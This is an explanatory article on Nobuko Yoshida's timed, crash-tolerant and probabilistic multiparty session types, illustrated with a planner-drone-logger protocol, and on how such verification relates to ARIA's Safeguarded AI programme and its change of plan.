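# Nobuko Yoshida's timed, fault-tolerant and probabilistic session types and their use for safe autonomous systems

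## What session types guarantee and why a safe-AI programme funded them

A session type is a formal description of a communication protocol. It specifies who may send which kind of message to whom, and in what order, so that a checker can compare a program's code with the protocol before the program runs. Ordinary types let a compiler catch errors in the use of single values, such as adding a number to a name. Session types extend this early checking to whole conversations between programs.

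The first session types handled two parties. Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced multiparty session types in a 2008 paper. These describe a protocol among any number of participants, which are the communicating programs or machines. The paper won an award in 2018 for its influence over the preceding decade. According to the University of Oxford's *Nobuko Yoshida* profile, monitoring software that grew out of this work runs in the computing infrastructure of the US Ocean Observatories Initiative. Yoshida holds the Christopher Strachey Chair of Computing at Oxford, where she works on specifying and verifying protocols.

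In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, began funding a project of Yoshida's within Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. A small protocol can show what session types might offer such a programme.

### A planner, a drone and a logger

A planner sends a drone the number of a task. The drone answers "done" or "refused", and the planner tells a logger which of the two it was. The global type is the description of this whole protocol, seen from outside all participants. In the notation of Pischke and Yoshida (2026), in *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols*, it looks like this:

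```
planner → drone ⟨nat⟩;
drone → planner {
    done:     planner → logger { done: end },
    refused:  planner → logger { refused: end }
}
```

Here ⟨nat⟩ means that the message carries a natural number, and the braces list the labels among which the sender chooses.

Each program needs instructions for its own part only, and a participant may not see every message. The drone, for instance, never learns what the planner tells the logger. A procedure called projection therefore derives a local type for each participant, the part of the protocol that this participant must follow. It walks through the global type and turns each message that the participant sends into a send and each message that it receives into a receive. Messages between two other participants drop out. The result for the example is:

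```
planner:  drone!⟨nat⟩; drone & { done:    logger ⊕ { done: end },
                                 refused: logger ⊕ { refused: end } }

drone:    planner?⟨nat⟩; planner ⊕ { done: end, refused: end }

logger:   planner & { done: end, refused: end }
```

The symbols ! and ? stand for sending and receiving a value. ⊕ means choosing one of the listed labels and sending it, and & means waiting for one of the listed labels and continuing as the received label specifies.

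The logger plays no part in the drone's choice, so projecting the two branches separately gives two different types, one in which it waits for "done" and one in which it waits for "refused". Because the logger has no advance information about which branch the others are in, projection has to merge both into a single type that is correct for both branches. The full merge rule does this by taking the union of the labels. A stricter rule that requires identical labels in every branch would reject this sensible protocol.

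Now suppose the designer forgets to notify the logger of a refusal. The logger must wait for a message in one branch and stop in the other, but it cannot determine which branch was taken. The two behaviours cannot be merged, so projection fails, and the designer finds the mistake before anyone has written a program.

With the local types in hand, a checker can examine each program alone. Here are two candidates for the drone, where `fly(t)` stands for the drone's own code and returns true or false, `◁` sends a label and `0` ends the program:

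```
passes:  planner?(t). if fly(t) then planner ◁ done. 0
                                else planner ◁ refused. 0

fails:   planner?(t). if fly(t) then planner ◁ done. 0
                                else planner ◁ delayed. 0
```

The failing program may send "delayed", a label that the drone's local type does not contain and that the planner has no instructions for. A program does not have to match its local type exactly. When sending, it may leave out some of the labels the type lists but may not add any. When receiving, it must accept every listed label and may accept others. A drone program that refuses every task therefore passes the check.

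### Three properties of a checked system

When all three programs pass, the theory guarantees certain properties of the system they form together. The most basic is communication safety, which means that no participant ever receives a message it is not prepared to handle. A message labelled "delayed" would violate this property.

Deadlock-freedom means that the system never stops while some participant still has a communication to perform. If the drone waited for a go-ahead from the planner while the planner waited for the drone's answer, both would wait forever. The system would still be communication safe, because no unexpected message would have passed between them, but it could not do its job.

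Liveness, which is stricter again, means that every participant waiting to send or receive eventually does so, provided scheduling is fair. Fair scheduling roughly means that a possible communication is not postponed for ever. In Pischke and Yoshida's formal version, from every state the system can reach, each pending action must have some continuation that completes it. Liveness can fail without a deadlock. Suppose a planner sends tasks to a drone in a loop and writes to the logger only when it quits. If it never quits, the planner and drone stay busy while the logger waits for ever. Pischke and Yoshida exclude such cases by requiring a *balanced* global type, which means that if a participant still appears in the rest of the protocol, the protocol must eventually reach it. The original example is balanced because both the "done" and "refused" branches lead to the logger.

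### Top-down and bottom-up checking

The top-down method described so far starts from a global type, projects it to local types and checks each program against its own local type. Projection is the method's weakness, because a crude procedure rejects some protocols that correct programs could carry out.

In 2019 Alceste Scalas and Yoshida proposed a bottom-up method that needs no global type. It gathers the local types of all participants into a typing context and analyses this context as a small model of the system. For the planner, drone and logger, the model has five states: the start, the moment after the task has gone out, one state for each answer, and the end. A checker can visit all five and confirm that no participant waits for a message that never comes. Engineers can choose which property to check, such as communication safety alone where liveness is not needed.

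When sender and receiver act in the same step (synchronous communication), checking a typing context for safety, deadlock-freedom or liveness is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. When messages can wait in queues (asynchronous communication), the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm settles every case. Pischke and Yoshida report that the top-down steps, projection and subtyping, take polynomial time, which is far less.

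Pischke and Yoshida proved that both methods accept exactly the same live systems, although researchers had long assumed that the top-down method had to accept fewer programs. Their proof uses an algorithm that takes any safe and live typing context and builds a global type for it, following the possible communications under a fair schedule and closing a loop whenever an earlier state recurs. The result holds when communication is synchronous, the global type is balanced, the checker uses the full slack described above, and projection uses the most expressive of four known procedures, which also takes the most computation. Under these conditions, the choice between the methods is a matter of convenience. A team designing a new protocol can write a readable global type, while a team with existing programs can start from the parts.

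Neither method, in its original form, covers time, failure or chance. The planner's local type sets no limit on how long the drone may take to answer. The theory assumes that every participant keeps running, so it doesn't cover a drone that crashes after accepting a task. Since the choice between "done" and "refused" carries no probability, a drone that refuses one task in a million has the same type as one that refuses half of them. Yoshida and colleagues later added clock constraints, timeouts and crashes, and in 2026 a probabilistic theory. These additions matter for real drones because late answers, dead batteries and chance events account for much of what can go wrong.

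### What Safeguarded AI asked for

The programme began from a complaint about testing. Developers usually judge an AI model by putting a finite set of questions to it, or by asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, objected that a clean result gives little assurance about situations that nobody tried. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wanted a statement of a different form:

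for every starting condition C in a family I: P(the system behaves unsafely when deployed in C) ≤ p

The family I may be infinite, so testing cannot establish the statement; that takes a proof. The proof needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable and sets the number p. In Dalrymple's sample specification, the AI system must have less than a one in 10,000 probability of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A proof certificate contains enough detail for a small, simple program to confirm that the bound follows, so a powerful AI can do the hard search for a proof without anyone having to trust it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper", in which only a system with a valid certificate goes into use.

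In April 2024 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for theory proposals offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The teams would devise languages with exact meanings in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. They were eventually to produce a single reference definition about as long as a dissertation.

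Two of the requests in ARIA's call bear directly on session types. ARIA wanted models that combine probability with nondeterministic choice, which has no probabilities attached, so an analysis must allow for the worst case. ARIA thought a single probability distribution would express too much confidence, and wanted the bound on harm to hold for every model in a class. It also wanted to build large models out of systems that run side by side and must agree at their interfaces. Projection and type checking ensure this agreement. The original theory of session types lacked probabilities, and Yoshida's project, as its title indicates, set out to add them.

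### Yoshida's projects

The project is called "Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory teams gives the project's title and status, Yoshida's name and her university, but doesn't describe the work. The status is "Closed", as it already was in an earlier version of the list on 6 November 2025, when seven of the 22 theory projects were marked closed and fifteen were still active. ARIA gives no reason, but the call had limited first-phase funding to September 2025, so the simplest explanation is that the project ran its term and did not continue into the second phase.

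The idea of joining session types, probability and AI safety is older than the programme. In 2023 Marco Carbone, co-author of the 2008 paper, received 87,000 Danish kroner for a research stay with Yoshida in Oxford, under a grant that appears in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Safer AI with Probabilistic Session Types (SAPienT)* (2023). Yoshida's grants also include a project on protocols for people and organisations that deal with one another through software agents, which UKRI's *Turtles* page describes. (UKRI is the UK's main public research funder.)

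A further ARIA project followed in April 2025, in the applications part of the programme. Yoshida leads it with Dave Parker, an Oxford colleague, and it concerns AI systems that analyse and automate business processes. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the team plans to model these processes probabilistically, analyse them with PRISM, and measure the AI systems against safety benchmarks. PRISM is a software tool that computes the probabilities of events in such models.

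Yoshida appears to have made no public statement about how dangerous AI may become. The closest is a joint comment in the same announcement, in which she and Parker welcome "rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety" and hope for quantitative guarantees that support safe deployment, but don't name a particular danger or estimate its size. Her projects and papers suggest that she treats safety as a problem of specifying and verifying systems of communicating parts.

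### The change of plan

The list already showed Yoshida's theory project as closed three weeks before ARIA announced a new direction. The original plan had reserved £18 million for a dedicated organisation that would train AI models to write world models and find proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that commercial AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of these abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition for this money shortly before applications closed and moved the funds to the mathematical toolkit.

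Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, she adds that the change was partly political, because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure, and the planned second phase for applications such as power grids and supply chains will not go ahead.

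The new plan is in some ways a better fit for session types, although the theory project had already closed. Dalrymple named auditable multi-agent systems as a target for the toolkit in the interview, and Ammann's list of possible applications includes the correctness of distributed protocols, which Yoshida has worked on since before 2008.

### How far a proof reaches

The main objection to the programme is that a proof covers only what its model and specification describe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) includes this limit in its definition, where a certificate shows that an AI system meets its specification "relative to the world model". If the model assumes gentle winds, the bound on drone accidents no longer applies in a storm. If the specification counts collisions but omits dropped cargo, a drone can satisfy it while dropping parcels on people. Critics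 go further and doubt that anyone can write down what safety means outside a computer, a claim that Dalrymple quoted to challenge it.

The programme's reply is that experts in each field, with AI assistance, would write the models in a language that people can read, and human teams would audit them. A bound that holds across a whole class of models allows for error in any one of them. During operation, monitors would compare incoming data with the model and raise an alarm when the two diverge. Ammann accepts the central point that, as machines take over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must inspect. In the current call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA accordingly asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions and has a separate team attack each verified system.

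This reply makes the objection manageable but does not remove it. Auditors find only the omissions they think of, and a monitor can compare only quantities that somebody chose to measure. Adding attackers is sensible, but it brings back the kind of testing that is inadequate according to the first thesis, although applied to a smaller target.

Protocols are comparatively easy to model because engineers design the messages themselves. A global type can therefore describe an exchange exactly, which nobody can do for wind or pedestrians. But it does not check whether the messages are true. In the example above, a drone that sends "done" from inside its hangar, without having started the task, passes every check.

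## Adding clocks and deadlines to a protocol

The planner's local type sets no limit on how long the drone may take to answer. Bocchi, Yang and Yoshida, in *Timed Multiparty Session Types* (2014), extended the theory so that a protocol can also specify when each message is due. Their motivating example is from the Ocean Observatories Initiative. A master computer requests temperature readings from an underwater sensor, each taking up to five minutes, and forwards the results to a third machine that collects them.

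A clock in this theory holds a real number that starts at zero and increases as time passes. Every message in a timed global type has two clock constraints, one on when the sender may send it and one on when the receiver may take it from its queue. A constraint compares a clock with a fixed number, as in x ≤ 5, and designers can build larger constraints with "and", "or" and "not". Each send or receive may also reset clocks to zero. Every clock belongs to one participant, and only that participant may read or reset it, since a drone, for example, cannot read a clock inside the planner.

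The theory also assumes that all clocks run at the same speed. Neykova, Bocchi and Yoshida (2017) write in *Timed runtime monitoring for multiparty conversations* that without this assumption "no global guarantees can be given".

### A deadline that nobody can meet

Suppose a designer adds deadlines to the first two messages of the drone protocol. The planner's clock is p, the drone's is d, and both count seconds:

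```
planner → drone ⟨nat⟩               send: p ≤ 5    receive: any time
drone → planner {done, refused}     send: d < 3    receive: any time
```

Neither participant resets its clock, so p and d always show the same time. The planner may send the task at time 4. The drone then receives it at time 4 or later, but it had to answer by time 3. The protocol has no legal continuation, even though both participants have obeyed it.

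Making the planner send by time 2 does not fix this on its own, because the drone could still leave the task in its queue until after time 3. A better repair lets the drone reset its clock when it takes the task:

```
planner → drone ⟨nat⟩               send: p ≤ 5     receive: d = 6, reset d
drone → planner {done, refused}     send: d < 3     receive: p = 10
planner → logger {done, refused}    send: p = 10    receive: l = 11
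```

Now d measures the time since the drone took the task. The drone has just under three seconds to answer, no matter when the planner sent the task, so it sends its answer before time 9. The planner reads the answer at time 10 and informs the logger, whose clock is l. Each receive comes at least a second after the latest possible send, which leaves time for delivery. If the protocol ran in a loop, all three participants would reset their clocks in each round, and the same deadlines would apply.

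Projection works as before, except that each participant keeps only the constraints and resets on its own actions:

```
drone:  planner?⟨nat⟩ {d = 6, reset d};
        planner ⊕ { done {d < 3}: end, refused {d < 3}: end }
```

Bocchi and colleagues proved that the projected local types, running in parallel with message queues between them, allow exactly the same sequences of sends, receives and delays as the global type. Their rules never let time pass the deadline of an action that is ready to happen. For example, before the planner sends the task, time can advance to 5 but no further. A timed global type therefore describes only punctual behaviour, and a separate check has to establish that real programs are punctual.

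### Checking a program against its deadlines

For that check, the researchers wrote programs in a small formal language with one new instruction. `delay(t)` makes a program wait for exactly t units of time, and every other instruction takes no time at all. Here are two candidate programs for the drone, with the choice of answer left out:

```
passes:  delay(6). planner?(n). delay(2). planner ◁ done. 0

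fails:   delay(6). planner?(n). delay(4). planner ◁ done. 0
```

The type checker keeps an imaginary copy of the drone's clock as it reads the program. In the first program, the copy reaches 6 after the first delay, which satisfies the constraint d = 6 on receiving the task. The checker then resets the copy to 0 and adds 2 for the second delay. Since 2 is less than 3, the answer is on time. In the second program, the copy is at 4 when the drone answers, so the checker rejects the program.

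Bocchi and colleagues proved type safety and time-error freedom for programs that pass the type check. Type safety means that a program remains well typed at every step of its run, so it exchanges the prescribed kinds of messages in the prescribed order. For time-error freedom, they added an error state that a program enters whenever it sends or receives outside the permitted time, and proved that checked programs never enter it.

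For protocols with loops, the proofs also require a condition called infinite satisfiability. Under this condition, either every participant resets its clocks in each round, or the constraints inside the loop contain no resets, upper limits or exact times. Later rounds then behave like the first, so the checker needs to examine only a limited part of an endless run.

The delay instruction is the weak point for a drone because the length of the delay is a constant. The proof covers a flight that lasts exactly two seconds, but the duration of a real flight depends on wind and battery charge. A programmer would have to make the duration constant artificially, for example by cutting off slow work at a time limit.

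### Time-progress

A system that has stopped makes no timing errors, so time-error freedom does not ensure that a protocol finishes. Bocchi and colleagues therefore also studied time-progress, the property that deadlines introduce no new deadlocks. A system with this property gets stuck only if it would also get stuck with all its delays removed.

To guarantee it, they put two conditions on the global type, feasibility and wait-freedom. A global type is feasible if every partial run it allows can continue to a proper end. The first version of the drone protocol fails this condition because of the task sent at time 4.

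Wait-freedom means that a receiver that checks its queue at any permitted time always finds the message there. *Timed Runtime Monitoring for Multiparty Conversations* (Neykova, Bocchi and Yoshida, 2014) gives an example without wait-freedom. A receiver is scheduled to collect a message at time 5 and then work for 14 seconds, finishing at time 19. The sender may send as late as time 8, and does so. The receiver then finishes at time 22 and may miss its next deadline, although each program followed a plan that fits its own local type. In the formal language, however, a program that is about to receive cannot let time pass, so the whole system stops if the sender is still in the middle of a delay.

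Software can check both conditions with formulas about absolute time. Let s be the time at which the planner sends the task, r the time at which the drone receives it, and a the time of the answer. For the answer to be feasible, the following must hold:

```
first version:     for all s, r with s ≤ 5 and s ≤ r,
                   there is an a with a < 3 and r ≤ a

repaired version:  for all s, r with s ≤ 5 and r = 6,
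                   there is an a with a − r < 3 and r ≤ a
```

The first formula is false because s = r = 4 is a counterexample. The second is true because a = 7 always works. The reset appears as a subtraction because the drone's clock shows the time since r. Wait-freedom of the task message requires that s ≤ 5 and r = 6 together imply s ≤ r, which they do.

Neykova and colleagues built a tool that works out which actions depend on which, follows each loop once, and passes such formulas to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Both conditions are decidable for infinitely satisfiable global types, so an algorithm can always determine whether they hold. In the worst case, the formulas can take extremely long to solve, although solvers have ways to reduce the effort.

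When the global type is feasible and wait-free, programs that pass the type check have time-progress as long as they take part in a single run of one protocol. Programs that take part in several runs at once must also be free of deadlock when their delays are removed, and none may join a new run after a delay.

### Communicating timed automata

Timed local types are closely related to timed automata, which are state machines with clocks whose transitions can be taken only while a clock constraint holds. In *Communicating timed automata*, Krcal and Yi (2006) connected several such machines by message queues of unlimited length and studied when they can be checked automatically. If one machine sends to one other through a single queue, an algorithm can determine whether the pair ever reaches a given state, such as a deadlock, but no algorithm can do this for networks in general. Unlimited queues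 create infinitely many situations to examine. Time adds to the difficulty because all clocks advance together, which coordinates even machines that exchange no messages.

Other researchers made the problem decidable by limiting the length of the queues or the shape of the network. Bocchi and colleagues allowed queues of any length but restricted the structure of the conversation. In each state, a machine either sends or receives, and deals with only one partner, and every action has a counterpart elsewhere in the network. They proved that these are exactly the networks that timed global types can describe, given their rule about the passage of time. If the global type is also feasible, the network never deadlocks, time can always advance, and the network can finish from every reachable state.

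The 2014 conditions exclude some working systems, such as a worker that may send any number of partial results as long as it finishes within ten time units. *Meeting Deadlines Together* (2015), by Bocchi, Lange and Yoshida, gives broader decidable conditions that a tool can check directly on the automata. The tool then builds a matching global description, in about half a second or less for small protocols.

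### Components that nobody can check in advance

A type checker needs source code in a language it can analyse. A drone from another manufacturer may come without source code, and much software is written in languages such as Python or C, which do not suit this kind of checking. Neykova and colleagues therefore generated monitors, which observe a program while it runs.

The designer writes the timed protocol in Scribble, a protocol language based on multiparty session types. The tools check feasibility and wait-freedom, project the protocol onto each participant and translate each local protocol into a timed automaton. A monitor between the program and the network then runs this automaton. It checks each message's label, order and type of content, and uses its own clock to check the time constraint. The notation can express common deadlines, including the standard email timeouts of five minutes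 for one command and three for another.

In detection mode, the monitor raises an error when a program acts at the wrong time, and keeps the message off the network. In prevention mode, it holds a message that comes too early until the first permitted moment. If the program has not acted by a deadline, the monitor raises a timeout error, which the program can catch to, for instance, stop a long calculation or restart the protocol with different settings. *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (2024) keeps the same constraints and resets but makes recovery from a missed deadline part of the theory.

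Monitoring gives a weaker guarantee than type checking. If every participant has a monitor, either all actions happen on time or a monitor reports an error. But a monitor cannot make a participant send its message if the participant has crashed or does not follow the protocol. Feasibility and wait-freedom therefore no longer ensure time-progress, only that the protocol itself does not cause the failure.

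Monitors also take time to run, which could make an otherwise punctual program miss deadlines. The researchers tested this in Python, with all participants on one computer. In a looping protocol with resets, the monitors caused no missed deadlines. The overhead was constant and came mostly from building the automaton at the start, as Neykova and colleagues had found in 2014.

A second test used a chain of 200 messages without resets, so small delays added up until a program missed a deadline. Both papers report that monitored programs completed 90 per cent as many correct interactions as unmonitored ones. But the graph in the 2017 article shows 71 per cent (25 against 35) when messages were 20 milliseconds apart and 88 per cent (130 against 147) when they were 100 milliseconds apart.

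In these tests the monitors also tolerated errors of up to half a second, because Python's clock functions are not guaranteed to be more precise on every system. A drone flying at ten metres per second covers five metres in that time. On an ordinary operating system, the method suits only soft deadlines, where a slight delay does no serious harm.

Some components can be proved to comply with a timed protocol even though no type checker can read them. *Semantic Logical Relations for Timed Message-Passing Protocols* (Yao, Iraci and colleagues, 2025) defines compliance by how a component behaves, whatever language it is written in. Every program that passes the paper's type checker complies automatically. For a sensor or foreign code, an expert can prove compliance separately, and the component can then join the system with the same guarantee. This takes more work per device than a monitor does,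 but it establishes compliance before the system runs. The paper's types describe the channel between two parties, whereas Bocchi and colleagues start from one global type for the whole group. A follow-up, *Mechanizing a Proof-Relevant Logical Relation for Timed Message-Passing Protocols* (2025), puts this style of proof into a form that a computer can check.

### Robots that move as well as talk

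A clock constraint limits when a drone may report, but not where it is in the meantime. Majumdar, Pirron and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Session Types for Robotic Interactions*, put movement into the global type as well. In their main example an arm sits on a cart, and the cart may drive only when the arm has folded:

```
Cart → Arm: fold;
dt⟨Cart: idle, Arm: fold⟩;
Arm → Cart: ok;
dt⟨Cart: move, Arm: idle⟩
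```

A line with dt means that the listed robots carry out their motions at the same time and for the same duration. Each motion's duration is known in advance. The system alternates between messages and joint motions. The model treats messages as taking no time, which is reasonable when robots move slowly compared with the network. Since time passes for every robot at once, the type checker rejects a program in which one robot is blocked waiting for a message while another is moving.

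In a further check, a solver must show that all the motions can happen together and that no two robots ever occupy the same space. It uses the conditions that hold before, during and after each motion, and a description of the space each robot occupies. The model treats carts as cylinders, so the distance between the centres of two carts must always exceed the sum of their radii.

The team tested the method on two carts, one with an arm mounted on it and one carrying an object. In the "handover" task, the carts met, the arm took the object, and both carts drove back. In "underpass", the arm lifted the object off the second cart, which drove under an obstacle and got the object back on the other side. Checking took 38 seconds for "handover" and 56 seconds for "underpass".

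Those two times were too short. *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) reports that bugs in the earlier verifier had left its collision checks incomplete. With the bugs fixed, the 2019 method took 37 minutes to check the handover. The proof certificates that Dalrymple wanted for Safeguarded AI are meant to catch such errors.

The 2020 version also removed a major restriction. In 2019 all robots had to stop and synchronise at fixed intervals, even if they were working in different corners of a room. The new version treats time as continuous and lets a message interrupt some motions, such as waiting. It also adds an operator, the separating conjunction, that splits the robots into groups which share neither messages nor space until they meet again. The solver can check each group separately, which shortened the motion checks considerably:

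| Task | 2019 method, bugs fixed (seconds) | 2020 method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch: the cart drives to an object and the arm grabs it | over 3,600 | 7 |
| Handover | 2,224 | 70 |
| Twist and turn: both carts and the arm move at once | 599 | 203 |
| Underpass | 187 | 114 |

In a test with carts on parallel tracks, checking time rose only in proportion to the number of carts, while the older method soon reached a 200-second time limit.

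A program that passes the 2020 checks is communication safe and deadlock-free, its motions are compatible, and its robots do not collide. One remaining restriction is that only one robot at a time may carry out a motion that messages cannot interrupt, and that robot must send the next synchronising message. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out complex manoeuvres by several robots.

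Their largest experiment was a sorting task with a cart, a modified open-source arm and a commercial one. The cart picked up an object, waited for it to be identified as red or green, and delivered it to the matching arm. People stood in for the colour sensor and the machine that loaded the cart because the team had no hardware for either. The cart could not measure its position, so it calculated it from its motor movements. Errors accumulated, and someone had to put the cart back in the right place after every delivery. The proof that nothing collides applies only when the cart's calculated position is correct.

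## Handling timeouts and crashed participants

The timed theory of 2014 is meant to rule out timing errors before a system runs. Later theories allow for late replies and machine crashes, and their types specify what the other participants do next.

Wait-freedom was one reason for the change. In the repaired drone protocol, the planner reads the answer at time 10 even if the drone sent it at time 6. Many common protocols do not work like this. Bocchi, Murgia and colleagues (2019), in *Asynchronous timed session types*, give the example of an email server that waits up to five minutes for a client's next command and reads it on arrival. In a wait-free version, the server would have to leave every command unread until the five minutes were over.

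### Receiving with a timeout

Bocchi and colleagues developed a theory for two participants that allows such protocols. A receive instruction now has a time limit, which can be zero (the program checks once and moves on), infinite or anything in between. The delay instruction accepts a range, such as "less than three seconds", so it can describe a flight whose exact duration nobody knows in advance.

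Without wait-freedom, however, two clocks can drift apart in a harmful way. Suppose the planner must send a task while its clock p is at most 1, then resets p and expects the answer while p ≤ 2. The drone must read the task while d ≤ 1, then resets d and answers while d ≤ 2. The following run obeys every constraint until the last step:

```

p      d
planner sends the task at 0.4 and resets p     0      0.4
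drone reads it 0.6 later and resets d          0.6    0
drone answers 2 later                          2.6    2
```

The answer is on time by the drone's clock, but the planner is no longer allowed to read it, so the system is stuck. If the drone had read the task at 0.4, both clocks would have restarted at the same time. Bocchi and colleagues proved that two matching types always make progress if each receiver takes a message as soon as it is available and the clock constraint permits. They note that receive operations in languages such as Erlang and Go already behave this way.

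This solution works only if messages also arrive immediately. If the task takes 0.6 seconds to cross a network, the drone resets its clock too late, even if it reads the task as soon as it arrives. *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* therefore dismisses the condition as infeasible for asynchronous communication. The 2019 guarantee that programs act on time also assumes that, timing aside, every awaited message eventually arrives, which fails when a drone crashes.

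### Abandoning a session early

*Fearless Asynchronous Communications* again allows any number of participants and drops the requirements of feasibility and wait-freedom. It relies instead on affine sessions. An ordinary session requires a program to follow its local type to the end, but an affine session lets it stop early as long as the other participants are notified.

The global types are the same as in 2014, and the new features are in the programs. Every send and receive can have a time limit. A `try` block holds an attempt at communication, and its `catch` block holds the code to run if the attempt fails. A `cancel` instruction gives up the rest of a session. Here is a more relaxed drone protocol, with times in seconds:

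```
planner → drone ⟨nat⟩               send: p ≤ 1     receive: d ≤ 1
drone → planner {done, refused}     send: d ≤ 10    receive: p ≤ 10
planner → logger {done, refused}    send: p ≤ 11    receive: l ≤ 11
```

Three programs for it might look as follows, with time limits in square brackets and `log`, `log_failure` and `return_home` standing for local code:

```
planner:  drone!⟨7⟩ [1].
          drone & [9] { done:    logger ◁ done [1],
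                        refused: logger ◁ refused [1] }

drone:    planner?(t) [1].
          try   delay(≤ 8). planner ◁ done [1]
          catch cancel. return_home

logger:   try   planner & [11] { done: log, refused: log }
          catch cancel. log_failure
```

The type checker requires each send or receive to stay within its permitted window, however long the preceding delays last and however much of its own time limit it uses. The drone reads the task by time 1, flies for at most 8 seconds and has 1 second to answer, so its answer cannot come after time 10. If the flight could last 9 seconds, the answer could come at time 11 and the program would fail the check.

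Suppose the planner sends the task at time 0. The drone reads it at 0.5, flies for 8 seconds and then stalls just before it answers.

1. As time passes, the rules of the theory subtract it from every remaining limit. Just after time 9, the planner's limit runs out and its receive turns into a timeout error.
2. The error produces a "kill" for the session, to which every other participant can react.
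3. The drone, still inside its `try` block, switches to the `catch` block. It gives up the session and flies home.
4. The logger has nearly two seconds left, but it also switches to its `catch` block and records a failure.
5. The rules discard any messages left in the queues, and the session is over.

The logger needs its `try` block because without it, the logger could run its code for "done" although no answer ever came. When a kill reaches a receive outside a `try` block and no message is waiting, the formal rules let the program continue into any of the receive's branches, with a dead channel in place of the message's content. In the Rust tool described below, a failed receive returns an error instead.

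*Fearless Asynchronous Communications* proves that checked programs remain well typed as they run, never receive a label they cannot handle, and do not deadlock. The deadlock-freedom proof covers programs that take part in a single session, with one program per participant, and it counts a cancelled session as properly finished. A system in which every flight ends in a timeout therefore counts as deadlock-free, and the paper proves no liveness property that would rule it out.

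Another idealisation is that the kill reaches everyone without crossing a network. A real drone out of radio range might not receive it, and could put "done" in its outgoing queue and finish normally after the planner had abandoned the session.

### MultiCrusty^T

The theory comes with a Rust tool, MultiCrusty^T. A designer writes the timed global protocol, and the tool generates Rust types for each participant. The Rust compiler then rejects a program that swaps a send and a receive or sends the wrong kind of content. But it accepts a participant that returns "OK" without communicating, and the others detect the failure only at runtime.

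Deadlines also depend on run-time checks. Each send or receive compares a clock with its permitted time window and returns an error if the clock is outside that window. In the theory, a kill can interrupt a delay inside a `try` block, such as the drone's flight, but in the tool, a program that starts a ten-second computation finishes it and detects a missed deadline only at its next communication.

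The researchers implemented 13 protocols. Eight came from earlier literature, including email, web and travel-booking protocols. The other five came from practical systems: a remote sensor that reports by satellite, a web browser engine, an Android motion sensor, a smartwatch's heart-rate monitor and a car key. The car periodically sends a wake-up message to check whether the key is near, and each round must finish within, for example, 100 milliseconds. The researchers express this limit with a single clock that resets at the end of each round.

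They compared the tool with MultiCrusty, an earlier version that has no time constraints and uses synchronous communication. Compiling the 13 protocols took about 1.75 per cent longer on average with the new tool, and every protocol ran within milliseconds. In a ring, where participants pass one message around, the untimed version was 15 per cent faster with two participants and 5 per cent faster with eight. When every participant sent a message to every other, the untimed version's advantage grew from less than 1 per cent to 15 per cent as participants were added, because the number of time checks rises quickly.

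These overheads are small for most software. However, the comparison on the 13 protocols included no artificial delays or timeouts, so it measured the overhead of checking deadlines that participants met, not how quickly a system recovers after a missed one. The tool also ends the whole session after any timeout, and automatic recovery remains future work. A drone must still behave safely after the session ends, which depends on the code in the `catch` block. The types check only that code's communication.

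### Planning for a crash

A protocol can continue without the lost participant instead of closing the session. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a participant may halt at any moment and never return. It adds a "crash" label to the labels that a receiver can wait for. No program can send this label, and the receiver takes the "crash" branch when it finds that the sender has crashed.

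Adam Barwell later put such branches into global types with Hou, Yoshida and Zhou (2023), in *Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures*. The drone protocol then becomes:

```
planner → drone ⟨nat⟩;
drone → planner {
    done:     planner → logger { done: end },
    refused:  planner → logger { refused: end },
    crash:    planner → logger { lost: end }
}
```

The designer also declares which participants are reliable, meaning that they never crash during the protocol. In this example, the planner and the logger are reliable. If the planner could crash too, the drone would need a crash branch while it waits for the task, and the logger would need one while it waits for the result. The designer can only declare a participant reliable or not, and cannot specify how likely it is to crash.

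Only receivers detect crashes. If the drone crashes before the task reaches it, the planner's send still appears to succeed, and the planner detects the crash when it waits for a reply. If the logger were unreliable and crashed, the planner would never detect it, because it receives no messages from the logger.

The 2022 theory works bottom-up and assumes synchronous communication. Its safety condition covers every state that the system can reach without a reliable participant crashing. In each of these states, a participant waiting for a crashed sender must have a crash branch. Crashes increase the number of states to check. In an example from Barwell and colleagues, a client looks up an internet address on a server. The basic model has 10 states and 15 transitions, but the model grows to 101 states and 427 transitions when the server may crash and the client can turn to a backup. Their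 tool passes such models to mCRL2, a program that explores the states automatically and can also check deadlock-freedom and liveness.

Bottom-up checking is undecidable when communication is asynchronous, whether or not participants can crash. Hou and colleagues made checking decidable by starting from global types, and proved that communication safety, deadlock-freedom and liveness still hold when any participant not declared reliable crashes.

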